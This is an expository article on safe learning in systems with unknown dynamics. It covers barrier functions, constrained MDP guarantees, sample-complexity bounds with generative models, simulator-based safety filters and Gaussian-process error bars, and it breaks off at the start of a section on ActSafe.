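# Safe learning in unknown systems: generative models versus a handful of usable samples

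## Keeping a system safe when its dynamics are unknown

Safe learning in unknown systems is the problem of keeping a system within fixed limits before anyone knows how it behaves. Examples are a robot in its first hour outside the simulator and an aircraft with a newly damaged control surface. The controller has to act before it knows which actions are safe, because the measurements that would show this come only from acting. Two fields study the problem. Control theory is the mathematics of steering physical systems by feedback, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Researchers in the two fields often mean different things by words such as "safe", "violation" and "sample", so a result from one field can look stronger than it is to readers from the other.

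### States, actions and dynamics

The state x of a system is the list of numbers describing its condition at a given moment, and the action u is whatever the controller can set. For a bicycle in a turn, *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) uses the sideways speed and the rate of turning as the state and the steering angle as the action. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the rate of change of the state, from the present state and action. A controller, or policy, is a rule for picking the action.

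Many of the methods with proofs assume a control-affine system, whose rate of change has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

f(x) is the drift, which affects the state regardless of what the controller does. g(x) is the input matrix, which determines how actions move the state. Doubling the action doubles its contribution to the motion, which keeps the safety conditions below simple enough to solve many times a second.

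Ray and colleagues test their method on a control-affine system with a single number as its state, and it will serve as the running example:

dx/dt = 1.5x + u.

The drift, 1.5x, pushes the state away from zero, and the push grows with distance from zero. The safe set, the states the system is allowed to occupy, runs from -0.2 to 0.2, and the system starts at 0.1999. The nominal controller, the existing controller that pursues the task and may be unsafe, applies u = -x. This is too weak to cancel the drift, so the state moves outward at a rate of 0.5x.

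### Forward invariance and Nagumo's condition

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some states satisfy every constraint and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent. Suppose the actuator in the running example could deliver at most 0.2 in either direction. At any state above 0.133, the drift would exceed 0.2, and the state would cross the boundary whatever the controller did. A third of the nominally safe set would therefore be unsafe.

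Safety therefore requires forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in a set never leaves it. Researchers usually prove this with a barrier function h of the state, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the running example, Ray and colleagues use h(x) = 1 - 25x², which equals 1 at the center, falls to zero at x = ±0.2 and is negative beyond those points.

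Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at Osaka, published the basic test for forward invariance in 1942. A state that starts in the safe set can never leave it if, at every point on the boundary, the state moves either inward or along the boundary. Motion in the interior doesn't matter, because a state has to reach the boundary before it can cross it. In symbols, the condition is dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state where h(x) = 0. At the upper boundary of the running example, the rate of change is 0.3 + u, so a safe action must be -0.3 or lower. The nominal controller applies -0.2 there, which moves the state out of the safe set.

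*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, provided that the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Suppose instead that the gradient is zero there, as when the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x³. If the state moves left at dx/dt = -1, dh/dt is zero at the boundary, so the inequality holds even though the state leaves the safe set.

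The dynamics must also determine a single future from each state, an assumption that *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes explicit. With dx/dt = √|x| and the safe set x ≤ 0, a state at zero may stay there forever or may leave along x = t²/4. A finite Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a function can change per unit of distance, rules out such cases. One of Nagumo's theorems, available in English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024), avoids both difficulties by requiring strictly inward motion on the boundary, but this condition is sufficient and no longer necessary.

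A controller that waits for the boundary before reacting leaves no room for error. Ames and colleagues therefore describe a condition that applies throughout the safe set: dh/dt ≥ -α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer the state gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. This inequality is the core of many safety filters, which replace the nominal controller's action when it would risk violating the constraint, usually with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. With α(h) = h, a filter in the running example would change the opening action from -0.1999 to about -0.2998. But computing that figure requires the number 1.5, which a designer facing an unknown drift does not have.

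### Never, rarely, or little on average

Forward invariance of the safe set gives zero-violation safety, meaning the system never leaves the set, even while it is learning. If bounded disturbances act on the system, this must hold for every disturbance within the bound.

A chance constraint is weaker, requiring only that a whole run stay within the limits with at least a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of sequential decisions with random transitions, a reward to maximize and a limit on expected cumulative cost. The cost is typically a penalty for each unsafe step, and the limit applies to the total per run, averaged over many runs.

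A policy can satisfy one of these guarantees and violate another. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps, each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per run may not exceed 1. Policy A steps outside exactly once in every run. Policy B stays inside in 99 runs out of 100 and spends all 100 steps of the other run outside. Both have an expected cost of 1, so they satisfy the CMDP constraint. If a chance constraint allows violations in 5 percent of runs, policy B satisfies it but policy A does not. Neither policy satisfies zero-violation safety.

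*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also notes, in general terms, that a policy with a small expected cost may still have a non-negligible probability of an unsafe run. A limit on expected cost ensures a low probability only if the limit is small relative to the cost of a single violation. For example, if every unsafe run costs at least 1, an expected cost of 0.01 means that at most 1 percent of runs are unsafe.

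In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) use "zero violation" to mean that the returned policy's expected cost is at or below the limit, with no allowance for exceeding it by a small ε. Such a policy can still visit unsafe states as long as its average cost stays within the limit. How hard it is to find depends on the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint.

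*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every learning episode. This is the probability that the learned model and its error bounds can be trusted, not the probability that an individual run is free of violations.

### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

A safety guarantee may cover only the policy an algorithm finally returns, or every policy it tries during training. Vignola and colleagues require the second and note that many CMDP algorithms guarantee the constraint only at convergence. In a simulator, a crash wastes some computing time and only the final policy matters. On a physical machine, the early policies are the most dangerous because the learner chooses them with the least data.

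Even a bound on total violation during training can hide violations in individual episodes. Liu and colleagues add up the difference between expected cost and the limit over all episodes, and count the total only if it is positive. Three episodes that exceed the limit by 2 and three that stay 2 below it therefore sum to zero. A stricter measure, which they also describe, adds up only the overshoots. Another measure, exposure, counts how many times a learner takes an action that is actually unsafe, and later caution cannot reduce that count.

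### Four kinds of access to data

A generative model gives the learner the most access to the system. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines it as an oracle that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state and action. The learner can therefore query dangerous states, such as the edge of a cliff, without sending anything there. This kind of access is also called a global simulator or random access. The oracle can be a physics simulator or a neural network trained to produce data, but a neural network that generates text or images is a generative model in this sense only if it answers such queries.

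*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), for example, closely bounds how many oracle queries a CMDP needs. But Ray and colleagues observe that building an accurate oracle usually takes many samples from the physical system, and collecting those samples is itself dangerous.

Without an oracle, an experimenter may still be able to place the real system in a chosen starting state and observe what follows. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) study this form of access in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*. It resembles querying a generative model, except that the real system follows the trajectory, so the starting state must be safe under every candidate for the dynamics. Software can offer an intermediate form of access. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) define a local simulator as one that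 the learner can reset to any state it has already visited. Most simulators can support this by saving checkpoints.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes only that the learner can make repeated runs, called episodes, from a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution of starting states. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) uses the term "episodic setting" slightly differently, letting the learner pick the starting state. With a fixed start, a learner that needs data from a distant region must pass through the states in between to reach it. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that this form of access mimics learning in the real world, whereas random access appears mainly in theory.

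The most limited form of data access is a single uninterrupted run, in which each state follows from the last and nobody resets the system. A serious mistake may destroy the machine and end data collection. Ray and colleagues work in this setting, using only the most recent states and actions. A learner with a generative model can imitate every other form of access by chaining queries, but a single run cannot replace a generative model. A sample count from one setting is therefore little guide to the count in another unless someone has proved a link between them.

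### What makes a sample usable

A large data set may contain very few measurements that are relevant to the next action. A usable sample is recent enough, close enough to the system's current state, and accurate enough to narrow down what the system will do next.

Recency matters because dynamics change. Suppose the drift in the running example had been 0.5x for years, until a fault raised it to 1.5x. Under the old drift, the nominal action u = -x pulled the state inward everywhere, and thousands of logged measurements would confirm that it was safe. After the fault, the same action drives the state outward, but the old measurements would still strongly support the conclusion that it is safe.

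Closeness matters because a measurement describes the dynamics only at the state where it was taken. A Lipschitz constant L also bounds the drift at other states. At a distance r from the sample, the drift can differ from the measured value by at most L times r. In the running example, a designer who knows that the drift is zero at x = 0 and that the exact constant is 1.5 can conclude that the drift at the boundary is at most 0.3. With a cautious constant of 10, the bound is 2, which is nearly useless. Too small a constant is worse because it gives a tight bound that is false. Schoellig and colleagues show the same danger with statistical models of a hilly road that has a stretch without measurements. With suitable assumptions about the shape of the terrain, the models estimate the missing stretch with error bands that reflect the actual uncertainty, but with the wrong assumptions they can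 give narrow bands around a wrong curve.

The samples need to include varied actions, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer knows only that dx/dt = ax + bu, and the nominal controller always applies u = -x. The measurements then determine only the difference a - b, which is 0.5. The true values, a = 1.5 and b = 1, fit the data, but so do a = 1 and b = 0.5. The action needed at the boundary is -0.3 for the first pair and -0.4 for the second, and more samples under the same controller cannot show which pair is correct.

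For noise-free linear systems, Schoellig and colleagues give a rank condition that, when it holds, rules this out: the recorded states and actions, stacked in one matrix, must have rank equal to the number of state variables plus the number of action variables. The running example needs rank 2, but the data recorded under the nominal controller have rank 1. Varying the action would fix this, but Schoellig and colleagues note that safety constraints may forbid the necessary experiments. Prior knowledge of b would also fix it, without any experiment.

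Safe learning requires some prior knowledge. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that if nothing were known about the dynamics, the system could leave the safe set immediately from any starting state. They therefore begin with an uncertainty set, which contains all dynamics consistent with prior knowledge and the data so far, and each informative measurement shrinks it. Strong enough prior knowledge can even replace the data. If the designer in the running example knows that b = 1 and that a is between 0 and 5, an action of -1 at the upper boundary is safe for every possible value of a, even before any measurement of the motion, though it is more than three times as strong as the true system requires.

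### The first millisecond

Under the nominal controller, the state of the running example follows x(t) = 0.1999e^(0.5t), with t in seconds, and reaches the boundary at 0.2 after 1.00025 milliseconds. With a measurement every 0.25 milliseconds, that is four sampling intervals. At the 1-millisecond measurement, the state is still inside the boundary by 25 billionths of a unit. If the same system started from 0.1, it would take about 1.39 seconds to leave, which allows more than 5,500 measurements, so the shortage of samples comes as much from the distance to the boundary as from the speed of the sensor.

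Methods that learn over longer periods have not begun to learn by then. Among the algorithms Ray and colleagues use for comparison, one tightens its bound on the model error every 2.5 milliseconds, and another retrains a neural network every 25 milliseconds. Until its first update, each relies entirely on its initial assumptions, and under the nominal action the state would be gone before either update.

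The first measurement gives the state's position but not its rate of change. The second, a quarter of a millisecond later, gives a first estimate of that rate, which can be used in a correction based on the last two measurements. The estimate's accuracy depends on the noise. In one interval the state moves by only 0.000025. If each reading can be off by 0.00001, the estimated rate can be off by 0.08, when the true rate is 0.1. Waiting for all four intervals cuts that error to 0.02, but by then the state has reached the boundary.

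## Learning from a generative model that answers any query

With a generative model, a learner can study dangerous actions without taking them. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Sharan Vaswani, Lin Yang and Csaba Szepesvári calculate how many queries this takes in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Their guarantees concern expected totals, so they are weaker than zero-violation safety, but they show how many more queries a stricter constraint requires.

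### From queries to a policy

The paper discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The paper uses a second reward, the constraint reward, in place of a cost limit, and requires its expected total to be at least b. Suppose a step inside the safe set earns a constraint reward of 1 and a step outside earns 0. A policy that never leaves the set has a total of 10, so b = 9.5 permits occasional steps outside. If such a policy exists, the Slater constant ζ is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5.

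The algorithm works as follows:

1. Query every state-action pair N times. The share of samples that land in a given state becomes the estimated probability of moving there.
2. Build an empirical CMDP from these estimates, add a small random amount to each reward, and replace the constraint level b with a slightly different level b′.
3. Set a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on the constraint, to zero. Find the policy that maximizes the reward plus λ times the constraint reward in the empirical CMDP. This is an ordinary problem without a constraint.
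4. If the policy's constraint total is below b′, raise λ. If it is above b′, lower λ. Round λ to the nearest point on a fixed grid and find the best policy again, for T rounds in all.
5. Return the mixture of the T policies, which picks one of them at random at the start of a run and follows it throughout.

The random amounts and the grid are included for the proof. The policies depend on the same samples as the model, so error bounds for a policy chosen in advance do not apply to them. The random amounts make one action in each state better than the others by a clear margin, and the grid keeps the number of possible policies finite.

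The mixture is necessary because a single deterministic policy may not be able to balance reward against constraint. Consider a vehicle with one state and two actions. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of 0, driving slowly earns the reverse, and the constraint total must be at least 5 out of 10. While the multiplier λ is below 1, the best policy is to drive fast all the time, which violates the constraint, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the best policy is to drive slowly all the time, which earns no reward, so λ falls. λ therefore hovers around 1, and about half of the T policies are of each kind. Their mixture has an expected constraint total of about 5, but the actual total is 0 in about half of all runs.

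The safety constraint does not affect data collection. The learner can query the oracle for any state-action pair, so it avoids both the exploration problem of having to reach a state before sampling there and the danger of taking the action on the real system. Running the finished policy on that system still carries this danger.

### What a strict constraint costs

Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may fall short of the best possible reward by ε and may also miss the constraint by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still lose ε of reward but must satisfy the constraint in full. Up to constants and logarithms, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the following numbers of queries suffice with high probability:

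- relaxed feasibility: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strict feasibility: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the first formula gives 4 million queries and the second gives 1.6 billion, 400 times as many.

The difference comes from how accurately the learner must know the constraint total. With N samples per pair, the error in an estimated total is about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Relaxed feasibility allows an error of about 0.1, so 100,000 samples for each of the 40 pairs are enough. The algorithm also loosens the constraint to b′ = b − 3ε/8 so that estimation errors do not rule out the best policy.

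Strict feasibility needs a safety margin instead, so b′ must exceed b by more than the estimation error. One way to gain a margin Δ is to mix in the safest policy with weight Δ/ζ, but this can reduce the reward by up to (Δ/ζ)/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues use this argument for episodes of fixed length. To keep the loss within ε, the margin can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is 0.005 in the example. An error of 0.005 is 20 times smaller than 0.1, so it takes 400 times as many samples. The theorem uses an even smaller margin, ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, and its proof halves that.

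Vaswani and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting the strict goal needs the same order of queries in the worst case. Their proof uses a family of CMDPs that differ only in a few transition probabilities, and the algorithm needs that many queries to tell them apart. Relaxed feasibility takes no more queries than solving the problem without any constraint. The best earlier bound for a model-based algorithm with the relaxed goal grew with S² instead of S.

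The algorithm takes ζ as an input, but a learner can estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra queries, or 160,000 in the example. A strict guarantee requires more queries as ζ shrinks. Raising b to 9.99 reduces ζ to 0.01 and raises the count to 4 trillion. Requiring that the system never leave the safe set means b = 10, which makes ζ zero. The formula then gives no finite number, so more queries cannot turn this guarantee into zero-violation safety.

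All these figures show how the number of queries grows, but they are far too low to use as query budgets. The proof multiplies them by at least 72 times a logarithm. In the relaxed example, with the failure-probability parameter at 0.05, that logarithm is about 60, so this factor alone exceeds 4,000. The algorithm may succeed with far fewer queries, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Large state spaces, several constraints and long-run averages

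Estimating every state separately is impractical when there are millions of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* replaces the table of separate estimates with a known list of d features for each state-action pair, and assumes that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features. The learner queries only a core set of roughly d pairs, chosen so that their features cover all the others. For a million states and 4 actions, with the other values as before, the relaxed bound for a table is 400 billion queries, while the linear bound with 10 features is 100 million. The linear method needs fewer samples because the features supply prior knowledge, and its guarantee fails if the real transition probabilities are far from linear in them.

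Safety often involves several constraints at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves sample complexity bounds that grow in proportion to the number of constraints, m, under relaxed feasibility and to m³ under strict feasibility. The strict bound for three constraints is therefore 27 times the bound for one.

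*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) drops the discount factor and studies the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Its bounds on the number of samples depend on the transient time B, which limits how long a policy takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting, and on the bias span W, which limits how much the starting state can affect the total reward. The learner must know limits on both, and the proof also needs a condition on the variance of discounted totals.

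Up to constants and logarithms, the sufficient numbers of queries are:

| Setting | Violation up to ε allowed | No violation by the returned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states and actions | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Linear, with d features | d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| m constraints | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Average reward | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) |

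For average rewards, a strict constraint multiplies the count by 1/ζ², with ζ measured per step. The discounted bound has the same form when ζ is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible total. In the example, ζ is 0.5 out of 10, or 5 percent, so the factor is again 1/0.05² = 400.

### The same order of samples without the oracle

A learner can match these rates without an oracle, with the episode length H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues study a learner that runs episodes of H steps on the real system. It needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility. With H = 10 and the other values unchanged, the counts are again 4 million and 1.6 billion, but each episode now takes ten real transitions. At 100 steps per second, the strict version would take about five years.

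The algorithm explores optimistically by adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward and subtracting one from its estimated cost. Both bonuses are largest for actions with few samples, so an untested action looks more rewarding and safer than estimated. This makes exploration efficient, but on a physical machine it steers the learner toward actions whose danger is still unknown.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the learner needs a known safe policy. Its discussion of related work describes the method as assuming a known safe policy and that policy's true constraint value. But as written, the algorithm takes ζ as an input and needs no safe policy, since none is listed among its inputs or run in any of its steps. A known safe policy would help supply ζ, because the policy's margin is a lower bound on ζ.

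As before, zero violation refers only to the expected cost of the returned policy. That policy is a mixture of all the policies the algorithm ran during training, including the earliest ones, so zero violation means that their average expected cost is within the limit. Individual policies can still exceed the limit, both during training and later if the mixture picks one of them. A later section covers how far any learner could reduce violations during training.

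### Querying a simulator before each action

Robots have continuous states and actions, so nobody can query every state-action pair. Instead, a safety filter can query a simulator just before each action, and only about the current state. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) presents such a filter, the implicit safe set algorithm, which is designed to ensure forward invariance. It needs only a black box that returns the next state, not the equations of motion or a control-affine system.

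The method starts with a safety index φ, which works like a barrier function with the sign reversed: the filter must keep it from becoming positive. For a mobile robot at distance d from an obstacle, the index is

φ = σ + (d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

where d_min is the smallest permitted distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are positive constants. The last term raises the index when the robot approaches quickly. Without it, the filter could react too late for the robot to stop. In one unsafe state that Zhao and colleagues examined, an index based on distance alone left the robot without any safe action.

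A design rule ensures that a safe action always exists. For n = 1, it requires k to be at least the robot's top speed divided by its strongest braking, which is the time the robot needs to stop from full speed. A robot that moves at up to 2 meters per second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs a k of at least 0.5 seconds. At full speed, the filter then starts to intervene at least one meter before d_min, although the robot needs only half a meter to stop. The only prior knowledge of the dynamics here is the limits on speed, acceleration and turning.

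During operation, the filter keeps the nominal action if the simulated next state has an acceptable index. Otherwise, it looks for the nearest action whose simulated next state does. It moves away from the nominal action in several directions, increasing the step exponentially until the simulator returns a safe next state. It then uses bisection to find the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

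At the upper boundary of the running example, the nominal action is −0.2. If the first step is 0.01 and the distance from the nominal action doubles each time, the search tries −0.21, −0.22, −0.24, −0.28 and −0.36. Only the last keeps the state from moving outward. Bisection then tries −0.32 and −0.30, which are both safe. Further bisection converges to −0.30, the correct action, without the filter being given the drift, which is 1.5x.

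The proof of forward invariance assumes deterministic dynamics, a time step close to zero, and at most one critical obstacle at a time. It also assumes that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to realistic time steps and adds a procedure that returns the robot to the safe set in finite time if it starts outside.

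Zhao and colleagues tested the original filter in Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark in which robots navigate to goals or push boxes among hazards. Combined with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the filter violated no safety constraints and earned about 95 percent of the reward of other safe learning methods. Two methods that learn constraints by trial and error kept violating them even with the permitted safety cost set to zero. Another method, which used a linear model of the safety cost learned from existing data, failed because the robots' motion was too nonlinear. The new filter also avoided violations on a four-legged robot with 12 action dimensions.

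In these tests, however, the filter queried the same simulator that moved the robot, so its predictions were exact. The queries took 98 percent of the computing time. Searching in three directions instead of ten cut the time by about 70 percent but reduced the reward by 26 percent. Speed remains a limitation in newer work. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that simulates the next five footsteps of a four-legged robot on a graphics card and updates its plan three times a second, whereas the running example allows about one millisecond.

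### Where the oracle comes from

The query bounds assume an exact oracle and leave out the work of building it. For a computer game, the simulator is the real system. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* gives Atari games as an example and contrasts them with CARLA, a driving simulator that only approximates real roads. A simulator of a physical machine gets its accuracy from physical laws and measured properties such as mass and friction, from recorded data, or from both. Zhao and colleagues also allow the black box to be a neural network trained on data.

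If the oracle's accuracy comes from data alone, more queries cannot replace real samples. Suppose engineers record 1,000 real transitions for each of the 40 state-action pairs in the earlier example and use the resulting table as the oracle. A billion queries would reproduce the table very precisely, errors included. By the same error formula, the error in a total would still be about 1, ten times the target of 0.1. Reaching the target would take about 100,000 real transitions per pair, and some of those pairs may be dangerous to sample.

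A barrier function trained on a learned model has the same weakness. The safety inequality holds for the next state the model predicts, but the real system moves to a different one. If the simulator in the running example had a drift of 1.2x instead of 1.5x, an error of 20 percent, the search at the upper boundary would settle on −0.24. The real state would then move outward at a rate of 0.06, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

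A margin can fix this if the error has a known bound. Suppose the predicted next state is wrong by at most e, and the safety index changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the filter accepts only actions with a predicted index of −Le or lower, the real index cannot become positive. But a reliable value of e requires real data or further assumptions. Gaussian processes, covered in the next section, are one way to estimate e.

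### Planning for a wrong simulator

Many robotics teams deal with simulator error through domain randomization, training a policy in many simulators with randomly varied properties, such as mass and friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail to keep a robot safe. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine simulators and 5 in a tenth. The average of 0.5 satisfies a limit of 1, but the policy has a cost of 5 on a real robot that resembles the tenth simulator.

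They also bound the damage. The expected cost on the real system is at most the average simulated cost plus the average of

γLD/(1 − γ).

Here D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. L is a Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost. Small errors accumulate over a long horizon. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, a mismatch of 0.001 per step can add almost 0.1 to the cost.

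L and D are unknown without real data, so SPiDR instead uses the variance among simulator predictions. At each training step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR adds a multiple of the variance of these predictions to the cost, which discourages the policy from going where the predictions diverge. If this penalty is at least as large as the true error term, the policy satisfies the limit on expected cost from its first real run. As and colleagues report that it did so on two robotic platforms.

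The guarantee depends on that condition, and agreement among simulators is only indirect evidence for it. If none of them models a loose joint, they can all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be close to zero. The multiple must be large enough to cover such gaps, and choosing it requires outside knowledge of how wrong the simulators might be. However, a larger penalty makes the policy avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

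### Safety after transfer to hardware

A robot can remain about as safe in the real world as in simulation even when its performance drops. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a small wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal. Its success rate fell from 98.3 percent in simulation to 90.0 percent in reality, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how the robot would perform in unfamiliar buildings.

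Results were weaker under the harder conditions in *UEREBot* (2026), where a four-legged robot has to dodge fast-moving obstacles on uneven ground. Over 200 real trials, its three success measures ranged from 64 to 75 percent, all lower than in simulation. The paper's explanations include noisy or missing obstacle measurements, brief occlusions, and ground contact that is more complex than in simulation.

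What a simulator records also affects how safely a robot learns to act. *OopsieVerse* (2026) introduces a simulator that tracks damage to objects, and uses it to train a robot arm to shelve a cereal box and pour water. In a small test on the real arm, policies trained with the damage information behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for policies trained without it.

A low violation rate can also be misleading. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies on household tasks. Policies without task-specific training appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of simulated runs, but much of this safety came from inaction. Of the runs where these policies engaged with an object, 30 to 54 percent had a violation.

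Peng and colleagues also tested policies on a physical arm, in scenes that approximately matched the simulated ones. They saw the same patterns of failure, but the simulated and real results agreed only partly. They conclude that simulation is a useful but imperfect indicator of real-world safety problems.

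## Learning a statistical model on the real system without leaving the safe set

When no simulator is accurate enough, a learner has to collect its data on the real system. Most methods for doing this safely repeat the same loop:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the data so far, with an error bar around every prediction.
2. Find the policies that are safe under every model that fits within the error bars.
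3. Run one of those policies, preferably one that visits states where the error bars are wide.
4. Add the new data and refit the model. The error bars shrink, so more policies pass the test in step 2.

The models within the error bars make up the uncertainty set. A policy that is safe for every model in this set is also safe on the real system, provided the set contains the true dynamics. Otherwise, a dangerous policy can pass step 2, and the learner may not discover the error until an accident happens.

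### Error bars from a Gaussian process

Most of these methods get their error bars from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. For each state-action pair z, it gives a best estimate, the mean μ(z), and a standard deviation σ(z). A kernel k(z, z′) sets how closely the function's values at two points are related. With the popular squared-exponential kernel, this relation weakens with distance, so σ is small near the data and far away returns to the value it had before any data were collected.

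The safety proofs need an interval that holds everywhere at once. If F is the unknown function, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|F(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

for every z and after every update. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ)).

Here n is the number of state variables, s is the size of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points. The determinant grows with the amount of information in the data. B is a smoothness bound that the designer must supply.

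In the running example, suppose the designer knows that the drift has the form ax and that the input matrix is 1. The kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ describes exactly such drifts, and B then bounds the size of a. With B = 5, a safety filter at the upper boundary must start with the same cautious action as before, −1. Suppose each measurement of the rate of change has noise of size 0.08, and δ is 0.05. The nominal controller leaves time for only four measurements near the boundary, which typically give a mean of 0.29, a σ of 0.039 and a β of 8.0. The drift could then be as high as 0.60, so the filter must still apply twice the control that the true drift of 0.3 requires. After 100 measurements, the upper limit on the drift is about 0.37.

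A β of 8 is large compared with the two standard deviations of an ordinary 95 percent interval, because the interval scaled by β must hold at every point, after every update, and for every function that satisfies the smoothness bound. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, observe that the theoretical value is often too large for practical use with standard kernels, so researchers set a lower one in their experiments. Those experiments therefore do not test the method that the theorem covers.

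Formally, B bounds the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions the kernel can build. A function with a larger norm can be taller or change more abruptly. Data alone cannot establish B, because a function can pass through every measurement and still have a sharp spike between two of them. If the designer of the running example had chosen B = 1, the initial interval at the boundary would have been −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes the true drift. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, advise overestimating the bound when it is unknown, which preserves the guarantee but can slow exploration.

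### Where the first safe policy comes from

The loop can begin only if at least one policy already passes the test in step 2. Some methods assume that a safe policy or control is known at the start. Vignola and colleagues require a policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin under every model consistent with the prior knowledge.

Other methods start from a set of states and a backup controller that can keep the system inside that set forever, whichever plausible model is true. For a drone, the set might be a small region around a stable hover. The drone can leave this region if, under every plausible model, its plan respects the safety limits and ends back in the region, where the backup controller can take over. If the next plan fails this test, the drone can finish the previous one and hover.

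Designers usually get the initial policy or region from a simulator, demonstrations or earlier data on the real machine. The methods therefore reduce dangerous data collection, but they still require enough prior knowledge of the system to keep it safe in one region. A backup controller based on a wrong prior model cannot be relied on to keep the system safe.

### Why data needs grow with dimension

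With a squared-exponential kernel, a measurement gives little information about distant points, so the learner needs measurements throughout the region where the system will operate. If ten values along each axis were enough, a system with one variable would need ten measurements, and a drone with six state variables and two actions would need 100 million. Smoothness reduces these numbers because each measurement then covers a larger neighborhood, but they still rise quickly as variables are added.

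Prajapat and colleagues prove how many samples any algorithm needs in the worst case to come within ε of the best reward. Up to constants, the minimum for a squared-exponential kernel is

(s²/ε²)(ln(B/ε))^(n/2).

Their method is guaranteed to succeed with about (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2n) samples. They describe this as close to the minimum, and the two expressions are similar in form. But with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, going from two state variables to six multiplies the minimum by 21 and the number that guarantees success by about 200,000. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the minimum contains the factor (B/ε)^(n/ν), where ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5, the same increase in variables multiplies that factor by about 1,600.

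These are worst cases. A learner with one task needs accuracy only in the states it visits while performing that task, and the more recent methods try to explore no further.

### Limiting the expected cost of every episode

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that must keep the expected cost of each episode within a limit. Its algorithm, ActSafe, starts from a set of policies known to satisfy the limit and explores before pursuing the task.

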